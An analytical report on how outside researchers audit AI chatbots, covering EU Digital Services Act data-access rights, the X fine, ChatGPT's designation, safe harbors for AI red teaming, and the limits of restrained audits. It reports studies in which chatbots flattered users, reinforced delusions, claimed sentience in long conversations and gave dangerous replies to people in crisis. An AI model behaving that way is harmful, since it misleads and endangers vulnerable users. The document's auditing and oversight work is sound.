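Systemic risks are harms that a very large service could cause or spread across society. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they include illegal content, discrimination, and damage to elections, public health or children. An audit of a chatbot's medical advice should therefore qualify if the service is large enough, but a comparison of how well two chatbots write poems probably would not.

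Researchers apply directly to the company. If it refuses, they can tell a national regulator or the Commission. The Commission looks for signs that the company is breaking the law systematically and does not give opinions on individual cases, so a complaint may help later applicants more than the researcher who made it.

Article 40(4) covers internal data, such as records that only the company holds, and its conditions are stricter.

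| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What the service already makes accessible to the public | What the company holds internally |
| Who qualifies | Researchers who meet the five conditions, with or without an institution | Researchers who also belong to a research organization and promise to publish their results free of charge |
| Who handles the application | The company | A national regulator |
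| Time allowed | "Without undue delay" | Normally up to 80 working days for the regulator's decision |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

If the regulator approves an application, it sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and to do so it must show either that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. Commercial concerns may justify a safer method of access, such as letting researchers analyze the data on a secure computer, but they do not automatically justify a refusal.

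Researchers could use this procedure to answer questions that they can't answer through a considerate outside audit. An outside team would need years of test queries to find out whether a chatbot fails once in a million answers, but might be able to tell from the company's own logs. Inside Telecom's *Europe’s Digital Dilemma and the Long Road to Regulating ChatGPT* raises the possibility that researchers could even request training data or a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A company would very likely object that these are trade secrets.

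This access comes with a good deal of supervision. Researchers must apply separately for each company, may not reuse the data for another project, and may not show it to the peer reviewers of their paper. The system is also new. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting in May 2026 to help launch the first requests.

### The fine on X

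On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision the following month, and Marsh and Seiling (2026) analyze it in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

For the first five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. It later told the Commission that three employees worked on them part-time. Its acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7 percent. X required applicants to answer its questions within two weeks but sometimes took more than a month to answer theirs. It steered rejected applicants toward a paid service that supplied equivalent data for at least $5,000 a month, which undermined any argument that the data was too sensitive to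 share.

The reasons X gave for rejecting researchers are stronger evidence that it turned away qualified people than its low acceptance rate, which may partly reflect poor applications. X rejected researchers because they were outside the EU or had no institution, and the Commission found that Article 40(12) allows neither ground. X also wanted research to be "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU, a standard the Commission considered too narrow. Under it, X could reject a study of election propaganda worldwide, even if the comparison would help explain propaganda in European elections.

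For outside auditors, the Commission's most important finding was that the scraping ban in X's terms is "in direct contradiction" with Article 40(12) when it applies to qualified researchers and public data. These researchers do not have to ask X first, because waiting for an answer could cause an undue delay. But X may not know who is behind a scraper, so if it blocks one, the researchers have to contact the company and show that they meet the conditions. Verfassungsblog notes that the Commission raised similar objections to scraping bans when it opened proceedings against the shopping sites AliExpress and Temu.

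For a researcher who qualifies, this right removes much of the problem with breaking a contract, because a company cannot complain of a broken promise if the law forbade it to demand that promise. But the right comes from EU law, so it may not protect a researcher if a company sues in an American court.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the problems. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access, screen applications faster, and change its terms so that they no longer forbid these researchers from scraping public data. X has six months to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient, but the Commission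 accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X has promised to stop forbidding scraping but not to allow it, so it could remove the ban from its terms and still block researchers' software. They also worry that the auditor will only confirm that X has an application form and a revised contract. They want the auditor to check the data X supplies against what appears on the platform, because official research data can leave out much of what users see. This is the better test, since the right exists to get researchers the data.

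### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing systemic risks, paying for independent audits and giving researchers access under Article 40. Coimisiún na Meán will help the Commission supervise the company because OpenAI's European base is in Ireland.

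The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* explains only briefly why ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine. ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web", which makes it a "hybrid service". Two days after the announcement, the Commission had still not published the decision itself, according to the legal scholar Tobias Mast. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) finds the classification defensible because many people use ChatGPT to search and the Digital Services Act lets a search engine present its results in any format. But lawmakers wrote the act mainly for services that distribute other people's content, and a chatbot also produces its own. Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to follow once they have enough users.

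Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the retrieval of information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the decision does not appear to separate the two. They say 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, which is only some of ChatGPT's users there. They argue that even if the chat function is not part of the search engine, it may be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

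Separating ChatGPT's search function from the rest of the product would be hard in practice. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that ChatGPT now determines automatically when a question requires a web search. An auditor who asks about chest pain may not know whether ChatGPT searched the web until the answer arrives. If the right of access covered only searches, the same question could be covered one time and not the next.

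### What is publicly accessible in a chatbot?

Nobody has yet settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as data that is "publicly accessible" in ChatGPT's interface. Unlike a post on X, the answer doesn't exist until someone asks a question, and the next person to ask may get a different one.

The case for including ChatGPT's answers rests on a comparison with search engines, to which Article 40(12) expressly applies. Google also assembles a page of results only when someone enters a query. If the article excluded everything a service produces on request, researchers would have little to collect from any search engine. Anyone can put a question to ChatGPT, so its answers are accessible to the public in roughly the way search results are.

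OpenAI could reply that a duty to give access to data does not require it to create data. A search engine mostly points to pages that already exist, whereas each new chatbot answer costs money to generate. That expense is a fair reason for OpenAI to cap the number of questions, but a weak reason to exclude answers altogether, because the company already generates them for anyone who asks.

If regulators accept the broad reading, OpenAI would have difficulty holding qualified researchers to a ban on automated questions. Under the narrow reading, Article 40(12) would do little for people who test ChatGPT's answers. They would have to rely on OpenAI's terms or permission, or apply for internal data under Article 40(4).

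Neither reading would make other people's conversations public. Bekavac and Palmieri want "publicly accessible" to cover whatever a platform actively recommends to users and all the metadata it sends to their devices. That definition suits social media feeds, where one post may reach millions, but it fits chatbots less well because the answer to a private question usually reaches one person, who has not published it.

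Listings in the GPT Store are more like posts, but it is unclear whether the right extends to them, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, not as a platform for content that users publish. On the same day, the Commission designated Reddit as a very large platform because its users share posts with the public. Researchers should therefore gain a right to access those posts. The answers that Reddit's AI search writes from them are open to the same dispute as ChatGPT's.

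OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of the ads it shows, which anyone can consult without asking ChatGPT a question. It began placing ads beneath answers in 31 markets a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe the conversations in which they want to appear. Publishing the hints would show whether a company had asked to appear beside conversations about symptoms of an illness, for example. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks the Commission should require this, but warns that OpenAI may object. The act requires companies to disclose how an ad targets groups of people, and OpenAI could argue that the hints describe conversations instead.

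### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

Auditors of smaller products, and auditors who don't meet the EU's conditions, have no comparable right. Their main alternative is a safe harbor, which is a company's promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test its system in good faith and within stated limits. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, called on AI companies to make this promise. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

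The team reviewed the early 2024 policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Several already had safe harbors for people who reported security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, but these generally did not cover research on whether a model produces hate speech, misinformation or other forbidden content. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety, though the team still found the scope ambiguous.

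Researchers who lost their accounts often had little recourse. The team found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. It knew of suspensions during public interest research at those three companies and at Anthropic, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In one case that was already public, the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the proposal, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests.

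This is good evidence that suspensions happen, but it does not show how often. Much of the other evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who would themselves benefit from a safe harbor. The authors acknowledge that they did not hear from people who had avoided such research entirely because of the risks.

Longpre and colleagues propose two separate commitments, because a company can shut down a study without going to court. One is a legal safe harbor against lawsuits. The company would treat good-faith research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, waive terms that prohibit it, and make no claim under the US copyright law against bypassing technical locks. The safe harbor could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some places even as a test, so the team also wants governments to provide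 protection.

A company could provide the technical safe harbor, which covers researchers' accounts, in two ways. It could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, and give each institution its own API keys to trace any misuse. Or it could keep its usual enforcement but offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers, and restore the accounts of those who had acted in good faith.

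API keys would not help every auditor. Wang and colleagues found that chatbots often perform differently through the API than in the chat window, so a team that wants to know what ordinary users see needs protection for its consumer accounts. An appeals process could cover those accounts, but a successful appeal may come too late for a study that depends on asking the same questions every day.

In return, researchers would promise not to disrupt the system or harm its users. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. That delay makes sense for a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, since criminals could use it before the company fixes the problem. It makes less sense when a chatbot gives bad advice about drug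 doses, because criminals gain nothing from knowing about the flaw and patients may follow the advice in the meantime.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, although that conclusion rests on the review of the same seven companies.

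### HackerOne's statement, clause by clause

HackerOne runs a platform on which companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, often for a reward. On January 20, 2026, it introduced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise about AI research, less than a page long, that participating companies can display on their HackerOne profiles.

It begins by calling good-faith AI research "authorized activity". That wording alone is valuable in the United States because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access without authorization.

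The next clause limits the promise to research on a system that the company owns or controls, and only if researchers report the research to the company while its program is active. Read literally, the clause gives no protection to an auditor who publishes without reporting to the company. It is also unclear whether the promise covers an audit that finds nothing wrong. The safest course is to send the company the results whether or not the audit finds a problem, before the program ends.

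The company then makes three promises:

1. It will exempt the research from any terms of service or usage policies that would interfere with it, "on a limited basis".
2. It will not sue the researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical measures that protect the system.
3. If someone else sues them, it will make known that they acted in good faith, provided they ask and it has the information.

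The exemption from the terms removes the usual grounds for suspending an account, but the company does not expressly promise to keep the account open. HackerOne's text therefore provides most of the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but little of the technical one. It includes no appeals process and no independent person to decide whether the research was in good faith.

The definition of good-faith research is broader than the one in older policies for security researchers. It covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which should include false medical advice. Researchers have to design the work to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to promote the security or safety of the system or its users.

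Those last words could exclude some important audits. When an employer uses a chatbot to screen job applicants, the user is arguably the employer, but a biased chatbot harms the applicants. A company that wants to protect audits of hiring bias should add people affected by the system to the definition.

The definition may exclude withholding findings until the company pays, unnecessarily damaging systems or extracting sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competing product. The rule against copying addresses companies' fear of distillation without forbidding large audits, because it depends on what researchers do with the answers rather than how many they collect.

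The promise applies only to the company's own systems, since nobody can waive someone else's rights. If a clinic adopts the statement for a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI can still enforce its own terms. A custom GPT may involve its maker, OpenAI and the outside service that its Action contacts, and a promise from one of them does not bind the other two. Such promises do not bind prosecutors either. Before testing, auditors should find out which companies' systems their questions will reach.

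Finally, researchers should contact the company before doing anything that the policy does not address or that may not count as good faith. This is sensible advice for an unusual test, but if auditors have to ask about every doubtful case, they are again seeking the company's permission.

### Companies' own research programs

Companies also select researchers for their own programs. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, described two companies' arrangements as of January 2026. OpenAI chose members of its red-teaming network through applications, commissioned the work and decided who would do it. Some members contributed as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could apply to a separate program for work on safety and misuse.

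Anthropic's disclosure policy at the time defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability that the researcher could report. Under the policy, researchers could do only the minimum needed to show the vulnerability existed and could not disclose it to anyone else without notice from Anthropic. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

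A policy that limits testers to the minimum proof of a problem works well for security flaws, because one successful break-in proves the flaw exists. It doesn't suit an audit that measures how often something goes wrong, because the auditors might have to stop at the first bad answer.

These programs can offer benefits that outsiders lack, such as free credits or deeper access to a model. But Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at the company helps, and that applicants without connections may never hear back. Researchers who hope to be invited again also have a reason to soften their criticism.

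### Bad actors and friendly researchers

Companies have reason to worry that criminals will use a safe harbor as an excuse. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison can claim to be testing whether the chatbot provides them.

Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on what people do, not on who they say they are. A court or reviewer would look at the conduct afterward, and anyone who had broken the rules or the law, for example by stealing users' data, would lose the protection even if they called it research.

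This argument is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway, but less so for decisions about closing accounts. If a company leaves an account open while someone extracts dangerous instructions, a later finding of bad faith will not undo the disclosure. Requiring advance approval for such tests is reasonable. Most of the audits described so far pose no such danger, since they involve questions about symptoms, school mathematics or the news. A company can protect the accounts used for those audits without giving anyone access to material it withholds from ordinary customers.

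The opposite worry is that companies will admit only researchers they expect to be friendly. The proposed remedy is to let independent institutions choose the researchers. Meta has already worked with the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its users' data. A company that insists on choosing for itself could publish its criteria, answer applications by a deadline and give reasons for each refusal, so that outsiders could see whether it was turning away its critics.

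Longpre and colleagues concede that a company could still pick a few agreeable partners and leave out those more critical of it. They suggest letting the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing resources with researchers, help select the institutions. Even then, people without an institution might have nobody to vouch for them, and a cautious university might refuse to vouch for a study that could annoy a company.

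Article 40(12) deals with favoritism better because the law sets the conditions and a company may not add its own. Experience with X shows that legal conditions are not enough when the company also processes the applications. The freedom to collect public data without applying first is therefore the most useful part of the right, and a voluntary safe harbor should include it too. Researchers could start work under published rules, and the company would have to show that they had broken one before closing their accounts.

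## What restrained audits cannot show

A safe harbor protects researchers but does not strengthen their evidence. Auditors who read public listings, ask a limited number of invented questions and leave other people's chats alone can often prove that a product fails. It is much harder for them to learn how often it fails or to show that it is safe.

### Claims, ratings and answers

A listing shows what a maker claims, which may not match what the product does, as Shen and colleagues found when they tested assistants flagged for hate speech. Ratings and usage counts are no better a guide. Among the 1,000 most used medical assistants in the GPT Store, Ogundoyin and colleagues found almost no correlation between an assistant's accuracy and its number of conversations (−0.03, where 0 means no relationship). More than 90 percent of the 6,233 medical assistants had no ratings.

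The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each assistant answered only one clinical scenario, which is a rough measure of its overall accuracy, and rough measurement pushes correlations toward zero. The calculation also left out the less popular assistants, which the researchers considered the riskiest.

Testing a product shows what it can do, but not how often users encounter the same behavior. The medical audit's main result was that 25 to 30 percent of assistants scored poorly, which does not mean that the same share of the advice people receive is poor. Fifteen of the assistants had more than 100,000 conversations each, and together they had more than twice as many as the 5,334 least used assistants combined. One bad assistant among the fifteen could therefore do more harm than thousands of rarely used ones.

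An audit's results also depend on how the auditors pose as users. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories. A second language model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies. In the chat window, ChatGPT-5 flattered the simulated user nearly once per turn. But the team did not check this simulated user against real conversations, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT flatters its users in general. The rate may be much lower for people who ask for recipes and higher for people who talk to it for ten hours about a secret discovery.

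### What a fresh account misses

Auditors often use new accounts with memory switched off, so that earlier questions do not affect later answers. This makes comparisons cleaner, but regular users have a history that the product may use.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. The researchers compared these answers with those from repeated API calls, which carry no history. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, 93 percent of the API answers included Tesla, but only 35 percent of the answers from real accounts did. On one medical exam question, real accounts produced all four possible answers, including some that the API never gave.

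A user's history may not explain the whole gap, because the API and the chat window can differ even for a new user. The researchers also chose exam questions on which the API's answers already varied. Still, an auditor who had relied on the API would have described both products' recommendations badly.

The same team tried to imitate real users by giving the models either old conversations from WildChat or a short profile of an invented person. The profiles came closest to producing the variety of answers that real accounts received, and sometimes exceeded it. This is encouraging for auditors who want to avoid using real users' data, but invented users could get equally varied recommendations that no real user would receive.

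A user's chat history can also make a chatbot more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American college students to use a study chatbot for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without context from these chats, and measured how often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking. Adding a summary of the student based on the chats raised this kind of sycophancy by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

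A test without history may therefore understate the problem for some models and not for others, and auditors cannot tell which without also testing with history. The study also shows how to get real histories fairly. The students agreed in advance, were paid and could delete anything they wanted to keep out of the study. Only six did so, removing 14 queries in all.

Neither study can show which part of a person's history changed an answer. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, isolated one part, stored memories, by running six models in open-source software that lets a researcher edit them. The models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, always with the same search results. When a memory recorded that the user preferred a publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A memory recording distrust of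 mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points.

Because only the memory changed, the result is strong evidence that memories can alter which sources people see. However, Hagar tested the models in research software, and ChatGPT or Gemini may store and use memories differently. An auditor could check this on the real product, without using anyone's personal data, by giving two test accounts different histories and asking both the same questions.

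### What a search misses

OpenAI publishes no complete list of the assistants in its store. According to Zhao and colleagues, a keyword search showed only 12 more results at a time, so researchers had to find assistants piece by piece. Zhao and colleagues' source data contained about 349,000. Shen and colleagues found 755,297 by searching for English words, but they probably missed assistants described only in other languages. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) puts the total at more than three million, though that figure may include private assistants that no search should find.

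Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore say what share of the store an audit covered. In the medical audit, researchers could remove irrelevant results, about a third of the 9,245 they found, but they could not see the medical assistants that their search terms missed. For example, they could have missed an assistant called "Ask Grandma" that recommends herbs for chest pain.

Auditors can estimate what they missed by searching again with a separate list of terms. Suppose the first list finds 6,000 assistants, the second finds 4,000, and 3,000 appear in both. The first list found three-quarters of the assistants that the second did. If the two lists are independent, the first probably found about three-quarters of all relevant assistants, which puts the total near 8,000. But stores tend to show the same popular assistants for many terms, so the true total is probably higher.

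### What official research tools leave out

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by using data the company supplies, but that data has gaps. Bekavac and Palmieri make this point with figures from *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, a study by Bekavac and Simon Mayer. The study used one test account on Instagram during the 2024 US election and one on TikTok during the 2025 German election. Software recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts and all the data sent to the browser. Bekavac and Mayer then looked for the same posts in the official research tools of TikTok and of Meta, which owns Instagram.

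On Instagram, 49.35 percent of the posts came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, which Meta's rules excluded from full research access for much of the study period. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers, which would exclude 11.45 percent of the same posts, and then to the current 100, which would exclude 2.47 percent. Bekavac and Palmieri give only the first figure, so a reader could wrongly conclude that follower thresholds still hide half of what people see.

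TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser. Other researchers made that count in July 2023, so it may also be out of date. Bekavac and Mayer found a similar gap at Meta, whose tool supplied 100 of the 236 fields sent with an Instagram post. Some of the missing fields appear to record whether the platform had added a warning to a post or limited its spread. The companies do not document these fields, so the researchers had to guess what each one meant from its name.

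Changing a threshold would not solve the problem of disappearing posts. Within weeks, 23 percent of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, including 46 percent of the political ones. Some of the missing posts had already passed a million views. A researcher who relied on the official tool afterward would see a cleaner platform than users had.

These percentages come from a single account on each platform, both set up to follow politics, so they do not describe a typical user's feed. But they show that the official tools left out material the platforms had recommended. If OpenAI builds a research tool for ChatGPT, auditors should check it against what test accounts receive.

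### Why the TikTok audits were hard to repeat

An audit's result may also stop being true. Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier studies of how TikTok chooses videos for each user. The work took about nine person-months. Some of the difficulties came from the earlier researchers:

- One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the other team's link led nowhere.
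- The papers left out details such as how long the automated accounts should watch each video.
- The teams had not released the videos they encountered, so nobody could tell whether TikTok's algorithm had changed or only its content.
- One study had built its test around a sports event that was long over.

TikTok also made the new audit harder: it had added many more advertisements and livestreams, and it changed the structure of its pages while the audit was running. It banned five of the team's accounts toward the end of the audit and 15 more afterward. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team had to give up.

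The earlier studies had found that following a creator affected recommendations most, while Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video mattered more. But when the team requested its accounts' data from TikTok under the GDPR, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same thing happened to ordinary accounts that used only the website. TikTok may have ignored the team's likes and follows, in which case the study did not test their effect.

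The conclusions also depended on how the team measured similarity. The feeds of users in different countries had very little in common under a strict comparison of hashtags, but looked fairly similar under a looser one.

These results do not show that the earlier audits were wrong, because the new team had changed the code, the topics and the watching times, and could not separate the effects of those changes from changes in TikTok itself. The team did reproduce one earlier finding. About 36 percent of videos matched a user's interests, within the earlier range of 30 to 50 percent.

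Chatbots can change even faster. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for the API version of ChatGPT-5 with another project's results from August, using the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing delusions, outnumbered helpful ones, such as suggesting outside support, by about ten to one. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same.

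Auditors should therefore date their findings and save the complete answers, even if they share the answers only with researchers who apply for access. Repeating a small set of questions every month would reveal more about a changing product than one large test, and would put less load on the company at any one time.

### When a clean result misleads

A weak audit can falsely reassure people. In the October test of ChatGPT-5, the API version behaved better than the one in the chat window, so a team that tested only the API would have given ChatGPT's users a more favorable report than the product deserved. Wang, Ho and Koyejo describe a similar risk with an educational chatbot for children, which might pass every test on a fresh account but become less accurate or less safe after months of conversation with a child.

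Auditors can make the same mistake in official audits. Bekavac and Palmieri complain that the auditors whom large platforms must hire under the Digital Services Act have mostly checked whether procedures exist. An auditor can confirm that a company has a form for reporting dangerous answers without finding out whether anyone reads the reports. X received the only critical report in the first round of these audits and then changed auditors.

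Wrongly clearing a product is in one way worse than wrongly faulting it. A company can publish a reply to an audit it considers unfair, but users who trust a chatbot because it passed a test may never learn that the test was too easy. Companies also have an incentive to quote a favorable result without mentioning the test's conditions.

It is better to publish clean results in words that are hard to misuse than to publish only failures, which would give good products no credit and readers a distorted picture. For example, an auditor could report, "We found no dangerous answers to 300 first messages, written in English from new accounts in October." By the rule of three, this result puts the failure rate for messages of that kind below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. It doesn't support the broader claim that the chatbot is safe.

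### When a gap justifies more intrusive access

If restrained methods leave an important question open, auditors may want access to real conversations or internal records. A proportionality test can help them decide whether that is fair. It asks four questions:

1. How serious is the possible harm, and what would anyone do differently if they knew the answer?
2. What is the least intrusive method that could answer the question?
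3. Who would bear the harm of the research, and would they gain anything from it?
4. Who decides, and do they have a stake in the result?

The second question does not require auditors to try every mild method first. A method that plainly cannot answer the audit's question wastes time and may produce false reassurance. But curiosity alone does not justify reading real conversations, even if reading them would answer the audit's question.

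Auditors might want to know whether a companion chatbot, an AI character that people talk to for friendship or romance, handles users in crisis badly. The possible harm is very serious. Kirgis and colleagues cite news reports of hospitalizations and suicides after long conversations with chatbots, though those reports do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths. The auditors' answer could lead a company to change its product or a regulator to intervene.

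"Handles users in crisis badly" covers several questions, and each needs a different method.

| Question | Least intrusive method likely to answer it | Whose conversations do researchers use? |
|---|---|---|
| Can it give a dangerous reply to a message about suicide? | Invented messages from a new test account | Nobody's |
| Do its replies get worse over weeks? | A test account with an invented life story and many sessions | Nobody's |
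| Have real users received dangerous replies? | Conversations donated by people who went through a crisis | The donors', which may also describe friends and family |
| How often does it happen? | Counts from the company's records, checked by outsiders | Potentially every user's |

Auditors should start with invented messages because a single dangerous reply may be enough to show that the product needs repair. They should report such a reply immediately, without waiting to learn how common it is. They should also avoid causing a false alarm among the company's staff.

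A longer test is harder, but *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) tried something similar, simulating one person over 30 sessions of mental health support. The researchers used their own assistant, which they warn is not equivalent to any consumer product, so auditors would have to run the 30 sessions on the companion chatbot itself. This would take patience and clinical advice, but it would expose no real person's conversations.

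Simulations can still miss what people in crisis write. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their logs included 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts. Chatbots claimed to be sentient much more often in longer conversations, which could mean that safeguards weaken over time or that such claims keep people talking. The study can't show how common these conversations are, because the researchers chose people who had reported harm, but the logs provide realistic material for designing better simulations.

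Donors bear most of the risk in such a study, since a leak could expose details of a personal crisis, while the benefit goes mainly to future users. Researchers should wait until donors are well enough to decide, let them remove anything they want, and delete details about other people. An ethics board should review the plan, preferably with advice from people who have been through a similar crisis.

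Collecting strangers' shared chats from the web would fail the test, however important the question. Donated conversations can show that dangerous replies happen, but researchers who collected shared links would expose people without learning how often they happen, because people in crisis may be especially unlikely to share what they wrote.

Only the company's records could reliably answer the last question in the table. Neither the auditors nor the company should decide alone whether the auditors get access to those records, because the auditors want the data and the company may dislike the answer. For a very large service in the EU, a national regulator can decide under Article 40(4). Most companion chatbots are probably too small for that rule, so outsiders would need the company's cooperation or a new law.

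### Companies' own usage studies

Companies already publish some figures from their records. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that 70 percent of consumer use of ChatGPT was unrelated to work, and Anthropic has published similar studies of Claude. These reports draw on far more conversations than any outside team could collect, but readers see only totals. Kirgis and colleagues point out that independent evaluators have to accept them without checking.

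*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) describes the same imbalance on social media, where platforms can study all their data and outsiders can study only fragments. The imbalance has a better justification with chatbots, because publishing the conversations would let anyone check a company's figures but would betray the people who wrote them.

Outsiders therefore cannot see which conversations the company left out, or how well its software sorted the rest. When an event is rare, even a low error rate can badly distort the count. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million involve a crisis. A program that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others would flag about 5,800. The company would report nearly six times the true number, even though its program sorted more than 99 percent of conversations correctly. A program that searched only for the word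 "suicide" could instead undercount, because it would miss people who only hint at it.

A usage study may also count crises without examining the chatbot's replies. If a company reports that few users mention suicide, readers still don't know how its chatbot responds to those who do.

Companies could make these studies easier to trust by publishing their definitions and error rates, and by letting an independent team label a random sample on a secure computer. Outsiders can run a smaller check themselves. Mosnar and colleagues discovered the missing likes and follows by asking TikTok for the records of their own test accounts. Chatbot auditors could send invented crisis messages and then request their own records. If those records show how the company classified each message, the auditors could check whether it counts crises correctly without reading anyone else's conversations.
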